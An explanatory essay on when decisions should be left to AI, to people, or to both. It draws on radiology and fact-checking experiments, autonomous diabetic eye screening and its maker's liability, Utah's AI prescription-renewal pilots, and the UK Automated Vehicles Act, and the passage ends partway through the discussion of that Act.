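A confirmed diagnosis is rarely available for a chest X-ray, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose X-rays already looked suspicious. The researchers therefore measured radiologists' accuracy by their agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. They asked the specialists for the probability that each condition was present, and counted it as present if the average was above one half.

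By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided judgement reached 0.88, so the two together contained more information than the AI alone.

Giving the radiologists the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and made them about 4% slower, but did not improve their average performance. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%. This improvement was modest, but it shows that the radiologists had something useful to contribute that the software lacked.

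The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of disease and did harm when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. About 48% of the radiologists did better with it than without. A hospital could not easily identify them in advance, because neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

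### Two mistakes in using the AI

Extra information cannot harm someone who uses it correctly, because she can always ignore it. The harm must therefore have come from how the radiologists used the AI's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues describe this with a formula adapted from the economist David Grether. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a condition is present:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from her own reading)

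For someone who weighed both sources correctly, b and d would both equal 1. In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. An AI result that should multiply the odds of disease by eight would multiply them by only about 1.7. The researchers call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

Underweighting the AI wastes information, but on its own it does no harm. If a radiologist gives her own reading its proper weight and the AI too little, she adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Any changes she makes to her decisions are therefore improvements.

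The harm comes from correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose a lung condition affects one patient in five. A radiologist notices a cloudy patch and puts the probability of disease at 50%, while the AI's estimate is 35%. Since 35% is above the 20% base rate, she may treat it as further, independent evidence of the disease. Giving it full weight would raise her estimate to 68%, and giving it the weight the radiologists actually gave the AI would raise it to 55%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same patch and is lower than hers, so it is more likely a reason to lower her estimate.

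The radiologists' estimates fit this account. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own estimates, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them on average. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correlation neglect would shift estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those readings the AI did move radiologists' estimates further from the panel's verdict.

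They then worked out who should read which X-rays, assuming a radiologist's reading costs about $10. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should read almost all the X-rays alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take more of the cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without the AI. Missing a lung disease can easily cost a patient far more than $100, so the results for higher costs are more relevant to a hospital.

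If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. The advice to keep radiologists and the AI apart therefore depends on radiologists making mistakes that better training might reduce. The participants had instructions, a video and fifty practice examples, but the experiment did not test whether longer training or months of feedback would help.

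### A rule for dividing the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) offers a general rule for deciding which cases to automate. The rule covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. For each case, the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. These probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true.

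If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At a score of 0.9 it answers yes and is right 90% of the time, and at 0.1 it answers no and is right equally often. V(x) is the probability that a person gets the case right after seeing the score x. The rule is to automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person.

V(x) reflects everything that affects her success, including what she knows, what she looks up, how hard she tries and how she misuses the AI. An organisation therefore needs only her success rate at each score, not a theory of her psychology. However, the method assumes that her success depends only on the probability the AI gives her, and not on how the AI expresses that probability or which other cases the organisation has automated.

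A person who used the score correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could copy its answer whenever she had no better information. Her V(x) would be at least max(x, 1 − x) at every score. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the rule automates a case only because real people sometimes reject a good answer.

An invented example shows how the rule works. A benefits office has 1,000 claims to check, and an AI gives each one a probability that the claimant does not qualify. It gives 600 of them a probability of 0.95, and staff who see that score are right 90% of the time. It gives the other 400 a probability of 0.60, and staff who see that score are right 72% of the time.

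| Arrangement | Correct among 600 clear claims | Correct among 400 doubtful claims | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every claim | 570 | 240 | 810 |
| Staff decide every claim with the AI's help | 540 | 288 | 828 |
| AI decides the clear claims, staff the doubtful ones | 570 | 288 | 858 |

A manager who compared only full automation with assisted staff would keep people on every claim and make 30 fewer correct decisions than with selective automation, which assigns each group of claims to whichever is more accurate on that group, the staff or the machine.

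The totals do not show who suffers from the mistakes. The AI refuses all 600 clear claims, so all 30 of its errors are people who qualified. Staff would make 60 errors on the same claims, but perhaps 50 of those would be payments to people who did not qualify and only 10 would be wrongful refusals. Automation would then halve the errors but triple the wrongful refusals. Agarwal and colleagues allow for goals other than simple accuracy, so the office could count a wrongful refusal more heavily than a wrongful payment before comparing the arrangements. It would have to choose the weight, and someone should be answerable for that choice. In the radiology study, the researchers inferred the weights from the radiologists' treatment decisions, which implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a miss.

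### The fact-checking experiment

To test the rule, Agarwal and colleagues first had to estimate V(x). In July 2024 they paid 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each, with a bonus for every correct answer. The statements came from a database that annotators had built from Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. Participants could search the web and were shown GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, had no internet access.

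People did best, relative to the AI, when the AI was unsure. At a score of 0.5, where the AI alone was no better than chance, they were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to follow the AI, so the best policy was to automate those cases.

In September 2024 the researchers tested five policies on new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. Where a policy let the AI decide some cases alone, participants saw only the other cases. The researchers then calculated how accurate the AI would be on its cases and combined that with the participants' accuracy.

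| Policy | Measured accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its score | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its score | 74.7% | 74.8% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad scores | 72.5% | 73.2% |
| People decide everything and see the exact score | 72.3% | 73.5% |
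| People decide everything without the AI's score | 68.9% | 67.3% |

GPT-4o on its own would have scored 73.3%. People who decided every case with AI assistance did about a point worse, and the best mixed policy did 1.6 points better. Hiding the AI's score on the cases left to people made no significant difference. The AI was unsure about those cases, so people could learn little from its score.

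The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the measured results, which is good evidence for the method in this setting. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people, so a person's success depended on more than the average score.

The time savings were larger than the accuracy gains. When people decided every statement with the exact score, they spent about 45 seconds on each. The best mixed policy cut the average to about 20 seconds, counting automated statements as taking no human time. An organisation with thousands of statements to check might care more about the time saved than about the 2.6-point improvement in accuracy.

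Unlike the radiologists, the participants gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved but trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. If so, a hospital should teach its radiologists how the AI performs, and a fact-checking website should show its volunteers how often they are wrong.

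### The same people with a better model

GPT-4o was two years old by the 2026 revision, so the researchers repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, and let it search the web. They used it to score 5,000 statements and combined the scores with the V(x) they had estimated in 2024.

| | GPT-4o in the experiment | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
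| People decide everything and see its score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mixed policy | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements going to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best mix beats full automation by 0.4 percentage points before rounding, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o on the same sample. Sol's best mix would still send people about one statement in seven, but most of those are near the edge of the middle band, where a person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

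These are predictions, with no new human participants. They assume that people who see a score of 0.6 from Sol do as well as people who saw 0.6 from GPT-4o. This may overestimate how well people would do, because a statement that Sol cannot settle with a web search is probably harder than one that GPT-4o could not settle from memory. But people who have spent two more years using AI may have become better at judging its answers. A new experiment could check both possibilities.

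Flaws in the answer key are also starting to limit how well the test can measure accuracy. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database and found that 12 had a wrong or ambiguous label and eight were Sol's mistakes. The sample is small, but it suggests that Sol's true accuracy is higher than 86.4%. At that accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points is hardly a reason to employ fact-checkers. An organisation that kept them would need some other reason, such as wanting someone to investigate complaints and explain verdicts.

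### When a more capable AI should decide alone

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why AI help improves some people's decisions and worsens others'. The benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information the AI supplies minus the loss from using it badly. If the loss is larger, the person would have done better without the AI.

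In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both flags came from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second would add almost no information. A doctor who counted it as fresh evidence would believe the chance was 83% when it was still close to 6.5%.

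The model measures this overlap with λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It also uses precision, which is higher when a source's errors are smaller. Let r be the AI's precision divided by the person's, and set the average squared error of the person alone at 1. If neither of them has any other background knowledge, the AI's error alone is 1/r. A person who averages the two opinions according to their precision, but ignores the overlap, has an error of

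(1 + r + 2λr) / (1 + r)²

The term 2λr is the cost of double-counting. Comparing the two errors gives the threshold for automation. The AI should decide alone when

2λr² > 1 + r

If the person already knows half of the AI's information, the AI has to be about 1.6 times as precise as she is before it does better alone than with her, and if she knows only a quarter, about 2.7 times. People who have information the AI lacks therefore remain useful for longer as the AI becomes more precise, as the radiologists' access to patients' clinical histories would suggest.

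By the same formula, if the overlap is 80%, an AI less than 0.6 times as precise as the person makes her decisions worse, so she should not see its advice. As the AI improves, its advice first becomes useful to her, and later the AI does better deciding alone. In the full model, which includes background knowledge, very high overlap can eliminate the middle stage, so the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

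Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving, but only given "stagnant human use of AI". Someone who learned to discount what she already knew would always do at least as well as the AI alone, so accuracy would never require removing her. They also assume that the AI will keep using the same kinds of information. If a hospital gave it patients' histories as well as their X-rays, the overlap between its information and the radiologist's would change, and someone would have to recalculate the threshold.

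The model helps explain why, in the pooled analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Across the analysis's 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, people with AI help still did better than people without it. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its tool improves doctors' decisions even when the tool would do better alone.

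### Effort and authority

People may make less effort when they expect a machine to decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give decision authority to an AI or to an employee, who has to make an effort to learn which choice is best. The AI's choices may suit the employer better, but the employee has less reason to investigate if she cannot act on what she finds. An employer who needs her effort may therefore leave the decision to her, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable.

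The fact-checkers did slacken, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its score was 0.5. But showing them the AI's scores reduced their effort by only about a tenth overall, and hardly affected the quality of the information they found themselves. In another experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%. The fact-checkers earned a bonus for each correct answer and finished in under an hour. An official on a fixed salary, with a queue of claims and a manager who dislikes overrides, has less reason to investigate each one herself.

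Selective automation can sustain people's effort by leaving them only the cases where their judgement matters, but it also means they see only hard cases. A trainee radiologist learns what a healthy lung looks like by reading many scans of healthy lungs, and neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens to her skill if the AI reads those scans instead.

### Radiologists and an AI in a working hospital

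In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists for years as they used an AI in their ordinary work. They studied 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight sites of a large American health system. The sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022, and about 63,000 of the scans were taken after the site had introduced it. The AI displayed an orange alert when it detected a clot, but a radiologist still decided every case. Regulators have licensed some medical systems to act alone, but most approved tools in radiology only assist.

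Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from their patients' later progress that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates cannot show which explanation is correct, and the model of Amin and colleagues leads to opposite recommendations in the two cases.

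Patients' death rates and the share of scans in which radiologists found a clot hardly changed after the AI was introduced. The average radiologist read almost twice as many scans a month, but the workforce had also changed, so the AI may not be the cause. For the typical radiologist, more than 99% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan. The AI therefore served mainly as a second check and rarely got an urgent case read sooner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave estimates of the AI's causal effect to later work.

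With an agreement rate of 97%, a hospital might let the AI clear negative scans alone, which would remove almost nine in ten scans from the radiologists' queue. But radiologists diagnosed a clot in 1.6% of all scans, about a thousand, after the AI had found none. Automation would have left those patients untreated, which would have spared them unnecessary blood thinners if the radiologists were wrong, but an untreated embolism kills more than 30% of people who have one.

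When patients in this group had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. This doesn't establish which of them was right about the original scan, because treatment could have dissolved some of the clots in the meantime and only 3.8% of all patients returned for a second scan. Before automating, a hospital would need independent specialists to review a sample of these disagreements.

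### What accuracy leaves out

All of these comparisons require a known right answer. Five specialists supplied it for the X-rays, and Wikipedia annotators supplied it for the statements, which were politically neutral. No similar panel could supply it for parole or disability claims, where people disagree about the standard itself. Without known right answers, an agency cannot calibrate x or estimate V(x). It could use past officials' decisions instead, but then the rule would favour whichever decider agreed with those officials most often, including when the officials' decisions were unfair.

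Small experiments also miss rare failures. If a type of failure never occurs in 324 independent cases, its true rate could still be almost one in 100. At that rate, a health system that reads 60,000 scans would have more than 500 failures. Radiologists make rare mistakes too, but different radiologists make different ones, while one program can repeat the same mistake at every site until somebody notices.

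Selective automation makes it harder to notice when a model's accuracy falls. A model that was right 95% of the time last year may do worse after a change in the benefit rules or a switch to a new X-ray machine. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an organisation can recalibrate the scores as conditions change, but this requires correct answers, which nobody produces for the clear cases once the AI decides them. The benefits office could send a random sample of these cases to staff who cannot see the AI's answer. If it checked 30 of the 600 clear claims each month, it would find one or two errors on average. These checks would quickly reveal a sudden collapse in accuracy, but a slow decline might take many months to show.

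The calculation leaves out the duty to explain, but selective automation does at least give each case a single decider. An employee who settles a doubtful claim without seeing the AI's score makes the decision herself and can explain it to a claimant or an appeal panel. For the clear claims, the person to question is the official who set the cut-off. He can show how accurate the AI and the staff were at each score, and defend the weight he gave to wrongful refusals.

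That explains why the office let the AI decide claims of that kind, but not why the AI refused a particular claimant. A score of 0.95 means that most people with similar scores do not qualify, but it doesn't show whether she is one of the 30 who do. The office could require the software to give specific reasons for a refusal and let her ask for a person to review it. Neither experiment tested how many of the 30 would ask for a review, or how often the review would correct the mistake.

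## Autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, with the maker carrying liability

Most medical AI advises a doctor, who then decides. In 2018, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the diagnosis when a clinic uses the device as approved. A newer company, Doctronic, hopes to renew prescriptions in Utah without a doctor's approval, but a doctor still approves each one.

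### A visit to the clinic

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. With IDx-DR, patients can have the exam at the primary-care clinic they already visit.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. An operator with as little as four hours' training takes two pictures of each eye. One algorithm checks within seconds whether the pictures are sharp, well exposed and show the right part of the retina. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils, waits up to half an hour and makes up to three more attempts. In the trial, about two thirds of patients needed only one set of pictures,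 and about a quarter needed the drops.

A second algorithm then looks for the signs an eye doctor would look for, such as bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels. It combines them into a single result, which no specialist reviews. The visit can end in three ways:

- If the device detects more than mild disease, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist, who examines her before any treatment.
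- If it does not, she returns for another screening in a year.
- If the pictures are still unusable, she has no result and needs a specialist's examination anyway.

The clinic cannot treat an unusable picture as a sign that the patient doesn't have the disease. In the trial, ten of the 33 patients with unusable pictures had it.

The device therefore has more authority over patients who test negative. A specialist checks every positive result, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary trip and some worry. Nobody checks negative results, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the next screening.

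### What the trials measured

In 2017 Abràmoff and his co-authors enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary-care clinics. After the device examined each patient, a certified photographer took wider pictures of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. Expert readers at a specialist centre graded these images without seeing the device's results. The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people.

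The device detected 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87.2% after statistical adjustment. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 90.7% after the researchers corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients. Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had discussed with the FDA. The device also flagged 47 of the 51 people whose disease threatened their sight.

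In this group, 27% of positive results were false alarms, and about 4% of negative results missed the disease. At a clinic with fewer high-risk patients, a larger share of positive results would be false alarms and a smaller share of negative results would be misses.

The maker, founded by Michael Abràmoff, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the data were final. The missing data are a bigger concern, because 40 patients had no completed expert grading. If all 40 gradings had contradicted the device, its sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%.

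In earlier studies, eye doctors who examined patients directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. This suggests that the device does better than many of them, but no eye doctors examined the patients in this trial, so the comparison is between different groups of patients. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Sensitivity fell by about ten points when ordinary clinic staff took the pictures and the researchers used a stricter standard, so a laboratory score alone would have been a poor basis for removing the specialist.

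*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the device frees specialists' time. The researchers randomised 105 working days at a crowded eye clinic in Bangladesh. All 993 eligible patients had the AI examination. On 51 of the days, patients the AI cleared could finish their visit without seeing a specialist. On the other 54, every patient saw one. The three specialists did not know which kind of day it was.

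The clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetes patients per specialist hour on AI days and 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 diabetes patients an hour on both kinds of day, and the AI completed another 331 visits alone. Across all the clinic's patients, visits per specialist hour rose by about 21%.

A completed visit is a modest measure of success. The clinic scheduled no more treatments for diabetic eye disease on AI days than on other days, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether the AI saved anyone's sight. The benefit also depended on a long queue of people ready to take each free place. A clinic with fixed appointments would have to change its schedule to get it.

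### The promise to pay

The American Medical Association (AMA) (2019), which represents US doctors, wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. For autonomous systems that screen, diagnose or treat, it says that party is the developer, who "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. It also says the developer should carry medical liability insurance and state in its agreements with users that it accepts liability. Abràmoff's company follows this policy. In the AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, he compares the company to a doctor, who is liable for her own diagnosis.

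The policy is fair in this case, although it suits the AMA's members and the association also campaigns to limit doctors' liability for AI. A primary-care doctor may not feel able to judge a retina, so making her answer for the device's reading would put her in a moral crumple zone. The maker can correct the device, and has a reason to do so if it pays for the mistakes.

A responsibility gap is also unlikely here, because the version in the trial did not keep learning and the maker knows that it misses about one case in eight. The maker can therefore insure against the harm those misses cause.

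It is harder to decide what the maker owes when the device works as expected and still misses someone's disease. A doctor is not negligent every time she misses a disease. If the maker has to meet only a doctor's standard, it could argue that a device with the approved error rate was good enough, and the patient might get nothing. If the maker has to pay for every harmful miss, it accepts more liability than a doctor does. The AMA refers to "misdiagnosis" without making clear which standard it wants.

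Under the AMA policy, whoever orders a clinic to use an AI system should bear the liability if the order prevents the clinic from reducing the risk. A legislature that adopted Lobel's duty to automate might then have to pay for the harm its order caused.

The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says the device is reportedly used in over 1,000 clinics and calls the maker's acceptance of contractual liability "innovative but exceptional". Because the commitment is contractual, it mainly governs liability between the maker and the clinic. An injured patient must still prove that the device missed her disease and that earlier treatment would have saved some of her sight.

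### What stays with the clinic

The FDA authorised the device for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. If a patient mentions floaters at the front desk, and the clinic screens him anyway and sends him home with a negative result, the maker's promise to accept liability would not cover the clinic's decision to screen him. The software may have performed as designed, but the clinic used it on someone who needed to see a specialist from the start.

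The clinic must also make sure patients act on their results. In the Bangladeshi trial the specialist worked in the same clinic, but an American primary-care patient may have to book an appointment elsewhere. Many of these patients already miss routine eye examinations, and some will miss the follow-up too. If a patient goes untreated, the maker might point to its accurate result and the clinic to its referral letter.

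Even when used correctly, the device can miss diseases it does not test for. Abràmoff and colleagues report that it did not flag six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. These misses do not count as errors in its accuracy score, although an eye doctor might have noticed the conditions. The numbers are small, and the researchers estimate that only about two of the six had glaucoma.

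How much the test's narrow scope matters depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. Someone who never sees an eye doctor loses nothing by taking it, but a patient who cancels an annual examination because the device found no retinopathy may miss the chance to catch another eye condition. Only the clinic is in a position to warn her of that risk.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic's AI would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state does not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract with the state. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the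 FDA had signalled it would not intervene.

A patient proves her identity, chooses a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, and answers questions about side effects and changes in her health. The AI checks her prescription history, then either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. About 190 drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but no controlled substances or injectables. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose.

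The plan removes doctors in stages. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handles that class alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases, and a third with random checks. As with the X-ray experiment, a clean record on so few cases would not rule out rare but dangerous mistakes.

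Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. The insurance provides money for claims but doesn't settle who is liable. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone.

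In May, the state published results for the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 65 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They thought 19 of the 28 referrals were justified and nine were too cautious.

When a reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. That figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an approval, but none checked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and may have been inclined to accept the AI's recommendations.

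The reviewers relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom and approved a renewal, a doctor reading its summary might also approve it, unaware of the symptom. The eye-disease trial avoided this problem by taking separate, better pictures of every patient. A comparable test in Utah would have doctors interview a sample of patients themselves, without seeing the AI's questions or its answer.

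About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to a status update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

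### Objections and the position in late 2026

Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in April 2026. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a renewal. A clinician then has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

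The objection is strongest for a drug that needs regular monitoring and a patient who has not seen a doctor for a long time. It is weaker when the alternative is a doctor who signs the renewal in a hurry, or a patient who runs out of medicine because she cannot get an appointment. In May the state office examined whether the AI should have access to patients' health records, and compared that ideal with the information doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is reasonable, but a doctor without the record can still notice that something is wrong and ask a question that is not on a list.

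Besides insurance, the AMA now asks that AI tools for diagnosis and prescribing work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating doctor, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. IDx-DR could meet that condition, because a primary-care clinic orders the test and receives the result. Doctronic's later phases would not meet it if most renewals went straight to the pharmacy.

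The state declined to suspend the pilot, set up a working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list. By the autumn, the AI was not yet renewing prescriptions without doctors, although early news reports had described it doing so and the system was described as autonomous. Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in its first phase in August, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from Hungary, reported in October that a doctor had to approve every renewal.

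Utah nevertheless expanded the programme on 5 October. The state approved another renewal service, a physiotherapy planner and an app from Nolla Health that can issue first prescriptions for acne, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). These agreements suspend some state enforcement but do not shield the companies or their clinicians from liability.

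HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how doctors review fewer of Nolla's AI prescriptions in stages. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them, and review those for the next 400 weekly, after they are sent. Later, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a patient it should have excluded. The licensing board, which Nolla consulted beforehand, chose a doctor to oversee the reviews.

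Every Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name, though no person writes it. In the final stage, that clinician might never see most of the prescriptions issued under her name. The immediate danger is small because the eight drugs are creams and gels with mostly minor side effects. But with riskier drugs, she could be blamed for decisions she had no chance to make. IDx-DR's maker tries to protect clinicians from such blame by accepting liability itself.

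### Dividing the work in radiology

In a July 2025 editorial, Eric Topol of Scripps Research and Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposed giving AI and radiologists separate roles. They think radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, which fits what Agarwal and his colleagues found in their experiment. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) outlines three arrangements. The AI can prepare a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or the radiologist can read first and leave the AI to draft the report. A hospital can also divide cases so that the AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

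Under case allocation, an AI might clear normal scans and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. Topol and Rajpurkar do not think the evidence supports complete automation. They want hospitals to run pilots that measure accuracy and patients' later health, and to share the results openly. They also want independent bodies to certify systems for clinical use.

IDx-DR already divides cases in roughly this way, but it only has to detect one disease in people without symptoms. An AI that declares a chest X-ray normal has to rule out everything a radiologist would report, including tumours, broken ribs and conditions too rare to appear in a trial of a few hundred people. A maker that accepted liability for such a system would have to answer for missing any of them. It could limit its promise to a list of diseases, but then the hospital would need someone to look for the others, and much of the saving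 would disappear.

### Payment without an explanation

Suppose IDx-DR clears a patient whose retinopathy is already advancing, and she loses part of her sight before anyone detects the disease. The maker accepts liability and its insurer pays, but she may still want to know why the device missed it.

The maker could probably tell her more about the miss than many other AI makers could. The software has separate detectors for different kinds of damage, so engineers could check whether one of them missed a haemorrhage. They could also check whether the damage lay outside the pictures, which cover less than half the area that the trial's expert readers saw. But the source code is private, and the maker's promise to pay does not entitle her to an investigation. The insurer could also settle her claim before anyone investigates. A fuller arrangement would require the maker to investigate serious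 misses and give its findings to the patient, the clinic and the FDA.

Someone also has to find the cases the device misses. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, which surveys autonomous eye-screening systems, notes that removing clinicians from the process improves access but loses a continual source of feedback. A specialist who finds advanced disease in a patient the device recently cleared may not report it to the maker. Random checks like the benefits office's would work here too, with specialists re-examining some of the patients the device cleared.

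## Driverless cars and the transfer of responsibility from driver to company

The maker of IDx-DR volunteered to accept liability for its device's diagnoses. Makers of self-driving cars would have less choice under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which lets a car drive itself on public roads with nobody watching only if a company answers for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat is then no longer responsible for most of what the car does. Few laws transfer responsibility so explicitly. However, most of the Act is not yet in force, and London's first robotaxis still carry a legally responsible driver.

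### Two companies that answer for the car

The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in the places and conditions listed in the authorisation. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car does not meet this definition if its driver has to watch the road, even if she rarely touches the wheel.

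Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", most likely the carmaker or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the car still passes the test. It must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. The government must put the company's name on a public register, so anyone the car injures can find out who answers for it.

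The authorisation also specifies one of two modes. In user-in-charge mode, someone in the car is in a position to take control. In no-user-in-charge mode, which suits a robotaxi, nobody needs to be, but a licensed operator must oversee each journey and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems. The division of responsibility resembles the one between the maker of IDx-DR and the clinic, except that the operator, who corresponds to the clinic, also needs a licence. Anyone who puts a car on the road with neither a person in a position to drive it nor a licensed operator commits a crime, and the maximum sentence is life in prison if the car kills someone.

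### What the person in the seat still answers for

A user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so she is not to blame if the car speeds or runs a red light. If the car hands her the controls just before a crash, and the crash results from something the car did while it was driving, she remains immune unless her own driving afterwards was careless.

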